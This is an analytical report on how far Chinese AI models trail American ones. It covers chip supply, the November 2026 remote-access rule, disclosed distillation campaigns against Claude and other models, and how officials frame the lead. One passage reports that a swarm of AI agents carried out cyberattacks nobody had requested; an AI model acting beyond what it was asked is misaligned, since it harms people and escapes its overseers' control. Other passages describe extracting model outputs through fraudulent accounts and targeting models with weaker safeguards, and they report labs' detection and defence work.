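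Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and the company plans systems of 8,192. Data moving across a system that large has to share parts of the network, so performance depends on how well the software places related work on nearby chips. Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run.

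The record has improved since then, but reports use "training" loosely. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that Huawei did not say which stage of DeepSeek V4's training used its chips. Pre-training on thousands of chips for months is a much harder test of the chips than later fine-tuning. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance.

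### The November rule and Z.ai's delay

ChinaTalk estimates that renting abroad is the largest source of Chinese compute. Tencent has a deal to use Oracle's chips, ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, and most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. In mid-November, BIS (2026) announced a rule restricting these rentals.

The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS set the licence threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 H100s. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres that share work count together, and the rule can cover chips that are already installed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. Some existing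 operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

A cluster at the limit is too small to train a flagship model. If 750 H100s each ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would need about 19 months to perform the 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. A lab could still rent smaller, unlinked clusters to run experiments or serve customers.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It released GLM-5.4 instead, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, attributes part of the delay to American labs' better defences against distillation. The rule came too late to have caused much of the original delay, though insiders think it could still push the release of GLM-5.5 into 2027.

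Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent chips abroad. An insider expects its next flagship model, Kimi K4, around mid-2027, and the company reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and the US government could still grant licences.

### Why the lag is shorter than the shortage suggests

A shortage of compute can be converted into months. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, and the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year. The leader had the follower's present amount

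12 × ln R / ln g

months ago. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Better training methods also let labs get more out of each chip. If those methods tripled efficiency every year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year.

| American compute per Chinese unit | Lag from chips alone | Lag with better methods shared by both sides |
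|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 14 months |
| 16 | 36 months | 17 months |

The last column assumes that Chinese labs get each new method as soon as American labs do but run it on chips that are years behind. 80,000 Hours cites a similar estimate, a 13-month lag from compute alone. The measured lag has averaged seven months on Epoch AI's index, so a difference of three to ten months remains unexplained.

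**How published research helps followers.** A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Followers know which ideas worked, so they can skip many failed experiments and save compute, since experiments use most of a lab's research compute. Even so, MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A follower that copied a method on the day of its release would also need perhaps three months to train a model with it, which helps explain why Chinese models have stayed close but have not led.

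DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model uses while reading text, and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less computing power. A shortage of computing power gives Chinese labs a reason to look for such savings. But American labs can read the same papers, and a method that both sides use doesn't change the ratio of their effective computing power. Many of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with the most computing power.

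More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them now stay to work there. Recorded Future cites a ranking in which Tsinghua and Peking universities had more papers at the NeurIPS conference between 2021 and 2024 than any other institution. Strong researchers are probably why Chinese labs can absorb new methods so quickly. But American labs also employ many of the best Chinese-born researchers, so talent is unlikely to give China enough of an advantage to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

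**Distillation**, which means training one model on another's answers, saves computing power, but American labs can't save as much this way because their own models are usually the ones being copied. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 94% on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97%, and 62% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 72%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. A threefold reduction would shorten the 14-month lag in the table to about 7 months, the measured average.

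The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes half the gap and is worth as much as having four times as many chips, according to 80,000 Hours. The two figures agree if the gap in chips is 16 to 1, because a fourfold gain closes half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Distillation need not be the whole explanation, since any other advantage would shorten the lag in the same way. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, attributes their progress to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. It leaves out published research, which may matter more than any of the three.

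OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers. If a Chinese lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute used 80% of it for research, OpenAI would have about six times as much research compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's advantage lies in total compute even when models score alike. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model for more users, which benchmarks don't measure.

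Together, these explanations make a lag of months plausible without any single surprising cause. They also imply that the lag should grow if the shortage does. At 7.5-fold yearly growth, doubling the ratio adds about four months. Losing all computing power rented abroad would raise China's ratio in the earlier table from 5:1 to 8:1 and add nearly three months. Labs such as Moonshot would lose more, and DeepSeek might lose less because it has already adapted its software to Huawei chips.

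### What state money can buy

State money has already eased one part of the chip shortage. SMIC, the chip maker that the Big Fund backed, has more than enough advanced capacity to make Huawei's Ascend processors. SemiAnalysis calculated that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC could process about 45,000 a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 80,000 in 2027.

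Memory is now the better target for public money. Analysts expect the memory maker CXMT to raise its monthly production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. More capital could help CXMT expand production faster, but its workers also have to learn to make stacked memory with few defects. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's 2030 production would equal the computing power of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

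Public money can also pay for data centres, but those built with domestic chips are expensive for the computing power they provide. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost an estimated $6.4 billion and holds about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At that price, the entire 60 billion yuan of the National AI Industry Investment Fund would buy about 115,000 H100e, or 7% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

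Chinese state funds can't buy the most advanced lithography machines because the only company that makes them isn't allowed to sell them to China. Chinese versions probably won't be ready before 2030, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. State money also can't remove the need for an American licence for a data centre in Malaysia. Beijing could have eased the chip shortage in 2026 by letting its companies buy H200s, but it chose to protect the market for Chinese chips.

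## Copying from American models: the evidence on distillation

In tests, Chinese models lag American ones by less than chip counts would predict, and distillation could explain much of the difference. Some American officials call it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. American labs and agencies have published many figures on how often Chinese companies queried American models, but almost nothing on how much the answers improved the Chinese models.

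### What a stronger model's answers are worth

Strictly, distillation means training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. Customers of Claude or GPT normally receive only text, so outsiders train on the answers instead. Epoch AI considers it inaccurate to call this distillation, but the usage has become common.

The answers are valuable because good worked solutions to hard problems are scarce on the internet and expensive to commission. A developer pays for an answer once and can train on it many times. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described picking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. This example is from NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models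 To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A strong model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing practice tasks or grading the student model's attempts.

Distillation transfers some skills better than others. DeepSeek trained Qwen models of different sizes on R1's answers. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 93% on a standard set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97%. On harder contest problems it scored 56%, against R1's 80%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 29%. Factual knowledge also transfers poorly. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and Epoch AI notes that they often do worse on tests that require a lot of recall. Copied answers also cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning, so a lab still needs practice environments and the chips to run them.

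### Ordinary use and broken terms

Distillation is not illegal, and labs everywhere use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms do the same unless Anthropic gives permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese lab that trains a rival model on Claude's output breaks both rules. Anthropic calls distillation "illicit" when a company does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale, usually with fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

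Much of this access comes through a grey market that also serves many other people. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Chinese students, professors and programmers buy access to Claude from resellers at 70–90% below the official price. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' exchanges with Claude to model makers. A lab can therefore train on Claude's answers without sending Anthropic any requests, so Anthropic's counts will miss some of the copying.

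### What the American labs disclosed

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. On 12 February 2026 it sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to get around OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Lawfare noted that Google reported an attack that month involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

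Anthropic published much larger numbers on 23 February. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It had "high confidence" in these attributions, based on account and network data that led to specific researchers in DeepSeek's case. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

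Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, gave even larger numbers. The last column of the table shows the daily average for each total.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
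| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

In a June letter to lawmakers, Anthropic had put Alibaba's exchanges between 22 April and 5 June at 28.8 million, or 640,000 a day. If both counts are complete, Alibaba made at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, more than three times as many a day as before. Some of the increase may instead be earlier traffic that Anthropic traced to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

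The number of exchanges can overstate the amount of training data collected. Most of Z.ai's traffic over one ten-day period went to cleaning material that it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Even so, the volumes were large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have contained 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1.

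Outsiders can't check whose traffic it was, because Anthropic has published counts and descriptions but no logs. Its claims about training are even harder to verify. It asserts that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but an AI company doesn't normally see what customers do with its model's answers. Anthropic may have seen more than usual, since some labs used Claude to build their training systems, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. But Anthropic also competes with these labs and campaigns for export controls, and it argued in February that the copying strengthens the case for those controls.

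### The advisory of 8 September

Two days before Anthropic's second report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of obtaining this data.

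The agencies list the American models they say each company copied, but don't explain how they know. They write that DeepSeek copied 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025, and Claude 3.7, which came out after R1. The agencies may have been counting later versions of R1 and V3, or they may have got the dates wrong. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so the lists seem to mix ordinary use with breaches of terms. These problems don't refute the accusation, and the agencies may have secret evidence, but the advisory is weak public support for the word "core".

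### The House findings

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful techniques to copy American models, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee went further in their joint report of November 2026. Its third finding is that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In the foreword, the committees attribute the evidence of proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to federal investigations. They also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, so their finding is probably not independent of the earlier accusations.

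Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the same finding covers American data-labelling companies that sell training data to Chinese labs. A lab that buys this data gets some of the benefit of distillation without copying a model or breaking an AI company's terms.

### The replies

The accused labs have said little, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported on the February accusations. China's commerce ministry said the agencies' claims had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Chinese officials also accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", The Korea Times reports.

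Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. NDTV Profit reported in *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* that China began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic's September report, over the customer data they had sent to Claude. The investigation suggests that Beijing didn't consider Anthropic's whole report baseless, though it isn't an admission.

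China's January 2026 policy opinions on AI in manufacturing support distillation for industrial uses. But the government documents Reuters reviewed don't tell companies to copy American models, and Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry what counts as ordinary use of foreign models.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They have as much reason to play it down as Anthropic has to stress it. Their view fits the public record better than the American official's claim that distillation was the "main reason", because Chinese labs have published new methods and Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

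Anthropic's critics also point out that the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had used (Fortune, 2026). The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but has no bearing on whether Chinese labs copied its models or how much that helped them.

### Would a copied model show its weaknesses?

If copied answers account for most Chinese progress, Chinese models should do worse on new kinds of tests than on familiar ones, because developers collect answers only to the questions they think to ask. In an April memo, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, similarly wrote that copies can't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

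Some test results fit this prediction. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on CAISI's held-out software test than on the public one, but so did OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI distils its mini models, so a legitimately distilled model showed much the same pattern as V4. However, any weaker model might do worse on a harder test, so the similarity doesn't prove that DeepSeek copied.

Kimi K3 is the most discussed case. It came first in Arena's ranking for front-end code but did badly in government cyber tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so Kimi K3 would have learned little about them from Claude's answers.

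Anthropic's own research casts doubt on that explanation. The company found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous cyber or biological skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no figures and has an interest in making copied models look dangerous. Moonshot may also have trained less for cyber work, since none of the 35 benchmarks it published at launch tested cyber skills.

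Moonshot launched Kimi K3 only 37 days after the release of Claude Fable 5, which the agencies say Moonshot used to train it. American export controls cut off customers' access to Fable for part of that time. Pre-training a frontier model takes months, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last stage of Kimi K3's training. Older Claude models had been available for much longer and may have contributed more.

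Kimi K3 also beat Fable 5 in Arena's front-end ranking, which is hard to explain by imitation alone. A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher on tasks that can be checked automatically. If the teacher solves a type of problem 60% of the time and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student never trains on the teacher's mistakes and may become more reliable than the teacher. This is much harder for work that can't be checked easily, such as a research plan.

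Taking the overall lead by copying is still difficult. A follower can copy only models it can access, and Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models. Epoch AI argues that followers need new methods of their own to overtake the leaders, though catching up by copying would put them in a better position to do so. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

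Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly passed customer requests to Claude, which raises a separate doubt about the scores. If a lab does this, people who test its model through its website or API may partly be testing Claude. Anthropic describes this happening with customer requests, not benchmark runs. The problem doesn't affect CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, because CAISI ran those models on its own servers.

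### The autumn defences and what would settle the question

In the spring, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected copying, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Anthropic now gives customers summaries of Claude's reasoning, which are less useful for training, and asks suspicious accounts for proof of identity. With Fable 5.1 it also made the full reasoning harder to extract. The security agencies advise labs to give suspected copiers less useful answers without telling them, as reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers and not know why.

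The defences seem to have had some effect. Reuters blamed them for part of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Z.ai had earlier given up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills, but then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Alibaba moved its traffic to a second set of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Uren expects the grey market to adapt to anything short of a ban on everyone's access. The US government is also reluctant to punish the companies. In June, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, it shelved a plan to put more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist.

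The lag in 2027 won't show how much distillation matters, because the November chip rule took effect soon after the new defences and either could lengthen the lag. A lab could separate the two effects by training two copies of one base model with the same compute, adding an American model's answers to only one copy's training data, and comparing the copies on held-out tests. Chinese labs that hold such data could do this but have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic has studied distillation in its own models and could release its figures. For outsiders, the clearest sign of independent progress would be a Chinese model that leads a held-out test of a skill no publicly available American model has yet shown, since there would have been no answers to copy.

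## How developers and officials describe the gap, and what they argue from it

Lab leaders know things outsiders can't measure, such as how good their unreleased models are, and officials see classified reports. Both groups also want something from their audience, whether chips, investment, lighter regulation or tougher controls on a rival. Their statements about the gap are most useful when they go against the speaker's interest or can be checked against a later measurement.

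### What the speakers stood to gain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appears twice in the table. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* recounts a podcast interview he gave soon after DeepSeek released R1, and *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) relays AFP's report of his essay of 30 November 2026. Anthropic's July claim comes from *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). David Sacks's figure is in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and Zhang Yaqin's is in China Daily. Jensen Huang spoke to the Financial Times and Demis Hassabis to CNBC.

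| Date | Speaker | The gap, as described | What the speaker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Amodei | Could close by 2026 | Tighter chip controls on his Chinese rivals |
| November 2025 | Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive | "Nanoseconds" | Permission to sell more chips in China |
| January 2026 | Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind | Perhaps only months | Customers who might otherwise choose Chinese models |
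| Early 2026 | Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai | Widening | A stronger case for computing power and research money |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Closing rapidly | Tighter export controls and action against distillation |
| Not dated | Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser | Six to nine months | Support for light regulation |
| October 2026 | Zhang, of Tsinghua University | Two to three months | Prestige for Chinese AI research |
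| November 2026 | Amodei | Six to twelve months | Support for a slowdown that keeps the American lead |

Tang had the most to lose, because shareholders don't like to hear that a company is falling further behind its rivals. According to Stellar Moments, a site that summarises talks and podcasts, he said that Chinese labs publish their weights and scores, which lets them "feel good", while the best American systems stay private. He can't see those systems either, so his claim is an informed guess. Stellar Moments' *Can China's AI Lead the World in the Next Five Years?* (2026) summarises a January discussion between Tang, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team and others, and identifies computing power and a lack of adventurous spirit as the real bottlenecks.

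Huang had first said that China was going to win the race. Export controls had cost Nvidia most of its Chinese sales, and controls look futile if China has nearly caught up. Hassabis added that Chinese labs had yet to show they could invent something beyond the frontier. Two Chinese experts agree. In China Daily, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, said that China lagged in original innovation, and Tang called for more breakthroughs that begin in China. Their agreement makes the weakness more believable than if only an executive at an American competitor had described it.

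Anthropic described the gap as closing when it was asking for tighter controls, and as six to twelve months when Amodei was arguing that there was room for a slowdown. Both descriptions may be sincere, since Kimi K3 came out in the same week as the July statement and several stronger American models followed. But each also suited the policy the company wanted at the time.

### Forecasts that have come due

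In late 2022, after the first American chip controls and the release of ChatGPT, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Every lag Epoch AI has measured since then has been less than half as long. Chow wrote in July 2026 that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba seemed to have cut the lead from months to weeks. This was true of Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index but not on Epoch's. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post.

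In early 2025, Amodei forecast that the gap could close by 2026. By his own November estimate, it didn't, though he had said only that it could, and a Chinese model did lead one of Arena's rankings in July. He also hoped that export controls would preserve a two-year lead, part of which the United States could use for safety. By his own figures, the lead is now six to twelve months.

Zhang said that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. Epoch's estimates since 2023 range from four to 14 months, so he overstated the earlier gap and understated the current one.

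*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten post written after Kimi K2's 2025 release, estimated that tenfold more compute gave the United States a lead of one to two years. It predicted that copying and smuggled chips would keep China's lag within that range. The measured lag has been shorter, so the post seems to have underestimated how much following the leader helps.

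### How much slowing a lead can pay for

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He wants outside evaluators working inside each lab, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

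Suppose American labs work at a fraction p of full speed for T months while Chinese labs carry on as before. The lead then shrinks by

(1 − p) × T months

A lab with a seven-month lead could work at half speed for 14 months before a rival that kept its pace caught up. Amodei hopes that slowing down could delay the point at which models reach critical levels of ability by a year or two. If Chinese labs are six to twelve months behind and keep their pace, a one-year delay would let them reach those levels at the same time as American labs or up to six months sooner. With a two-year delay, they would get there 12 to 18 months sooner. His plan therefore depends on Chinese labs slowing down too.

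Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei proposes restrictions on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in his second essay. He also argued that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

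ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs would slow down too, because they depend on following American ones. It compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream and estimates that without that help they would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of six or seven. If American labs kept developing models but held each one back for six more months, Chinese labs would have nothing newer to learn from in the meantime, and the true gap might not shrink. Limits on compute would reduce the lead more. Using the growth rates from the discussion of chips, halving American labs' compute would shorten it by about four months, a painful loss that would still leave the United States ahead.

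The slipstream argument is weaker over a long slowdown, because Chinese labs could keep learning from existing American models and papers until they had nearly caught up. The argument gives good reason to expect that a short slowdown would reduce the American lead by less than the formula implies, but not that a long one would leave the lead intact.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead in compute, which he estimates at about nine to one, matters more than a few months' lead in research. He puts a leading American lab's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart and expects this to make its research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. By that rule, the American lab could match its rival's speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety work or customers. Parrack also considers the objection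 that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If three equal Chinese labs merged their chips, the American lab's research would be only about 1.1 times as fast as theirs.

Amodei's company stands to gain from a slowdown that preserves the current order. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he made his proposal. It listed on 19 November. Eleven days later Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, which is about a fifth of a seven-month lead if no other American lab fills the gap. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the dates. It also notes that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety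 measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The prospectus is better evidence of a real delay than Amodei's announcement, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### Opposite policies from the same short lead

Sacks argues that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". Trump opposed Amodei's proposed slowdown on similar grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The lag alone can't support this conclusion, because it doesn't show how much a month matters or how many months of delay a particular safety rule would cause.

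The argument also predates the short lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold data and services to AI developers and the military, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

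People also draw opposite conclusions about export controls from the narrowing gap. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China has kept narrowing it despite the restrictions, which supports the claim that the controls failed. Anthropic used the same trend to argue for stricter controls. Supporters can say that Chinese labs would have caught up without the controls. Settling the matter would require knowing how large the gap would have been without them, which no benchmark can measure.

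Trump wants to keep the lead too, but his administration has held back from some tougher measures, partly because Beijing can restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons makers need.

Chinese officials have little reason to join a slowdown designed to keep China behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Global Times speaks for the government's side, but it has identified a real difficulty. Amodei's third step needs Beijing's agreement, while the controls meant to make his second step safe give Beijing a reason to refuse.

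### Qian's objection

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, published a broader objection in December 2026. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, the implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better. Without a stated threshold, people can use "get ahead first" to argue against regulation indefinitely.

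In early 2025 Amodei wanted a two-year lead. By September 2026 he wanted one "as large as possible", and in November he considered a smaller lead sufficient for some slowing. This strengthens Qian's point, since even the person who named a threshold did not keep to it.

She attributes fear of China to beliefs that have little to do with the quality of Chinese models. These beliefs concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and its results (commercial success, open-weight use and wide adoption). She says people mistake official ambitions for achievements, resources for abilities, and a few examples for the whole picture. She examines whether each supposed advantage could change who leads at the frontier during a slowdown.

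Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive. But of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Qian's figures are good evidence against a mass return, but they are less informative about graduates who never left China, and more graduates now stay.

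China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power helps Chinese companies run inefficient chips, but it can't replace the advanced chips and memory they lack.

The Chinese state collects a great deal of data, and Chinese apps hold more, but companies rarely share theirs. Chinese-language material makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so Chinese and American labs pre-train on much the same web data. Recent gains in model performance have come increasingly from later stages of training, for which Chinese labs still buy specialised data.

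Qian concludes that these advantages would matter little during a slowdown. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination. Advocates of a large lead have mostly asserted that it would, without explaining how.

### An advantage in use or manufacturing

The best reply to Qian is that China could gain more from weaker models by using them more widely. In the strongest version of this argument, given by Astral Codex Ten, China could come out ahead if it builds its weaker AI into robots, drones and missile targeting while the better American AI mostly answers questions in a data centre. The post itself, however, argues that safety rules won't cost America the race. Yasheng Huang, in *The China Shock in the AI Era*, expects Chinese dominance in manufacturing and AI's effect on productivity to reinforce each other. Williams (2026),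 in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

The reply is right that benchmarks can't measure national advantage. A factory gains nothing from a model's skill at research mathematics, and Chinese models already lead by some measures of use. But the reply is an awkward argument against slowing down, because if wide use of good-enough models decides the outcome, a few months at the frontier matter less, including the months Sacks cites. The argument works against a slowdown only if the frontier is the United States' only advantage, so that losing it would leave nothing to offset China's factories.

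Parrack answers that companies could limit research and still deploy AI, and that nine times the compute would run about nine times as many AI workers. But his calculation doesn't cover the factories and engineers needed to build drones. Noahpinion's *Why I'm becoming a China bear* doubts the other half of the argument, predicting that China's state-backed attempt to capture global high-tech manufacturing will probably fail. For now, the argument is a good reason to measure adoption and industrial output separately from model performance, but it doesn't show that Chinese models are closer to the frontier than the tests suggest.

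### Choosing a number

An October 2026 article in China Daily cited the 3 per cent figure, Stanford's 2.7 per cent and DeepSeek's first place in OpenRouter traffic, but left out the eight-month lag that the US government's testing centre had published in May. It did print Yu's view that Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. A small gap suits a state newspaper because it makes Chinese policy look successful, but it also helps Americans who want tighter controls.

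American officials have used a lead of months to support different arguments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the testing centre's first evaluation as proof that DeepSeek was far behind, a claim that makes American policy look successful. Sacks presented a lead of six to nine months as a reason to hurry, which makes new demands look urgent.

People describing the gap can choose the unit and date of the comparison as well as the test. In October, China Daily cited Artificial Analysis for the claim that Qwen, GLM and Kimi models were close to the frontier. By late November, the rebuilt version of the Artificial Analysis index no longer supported that claim.
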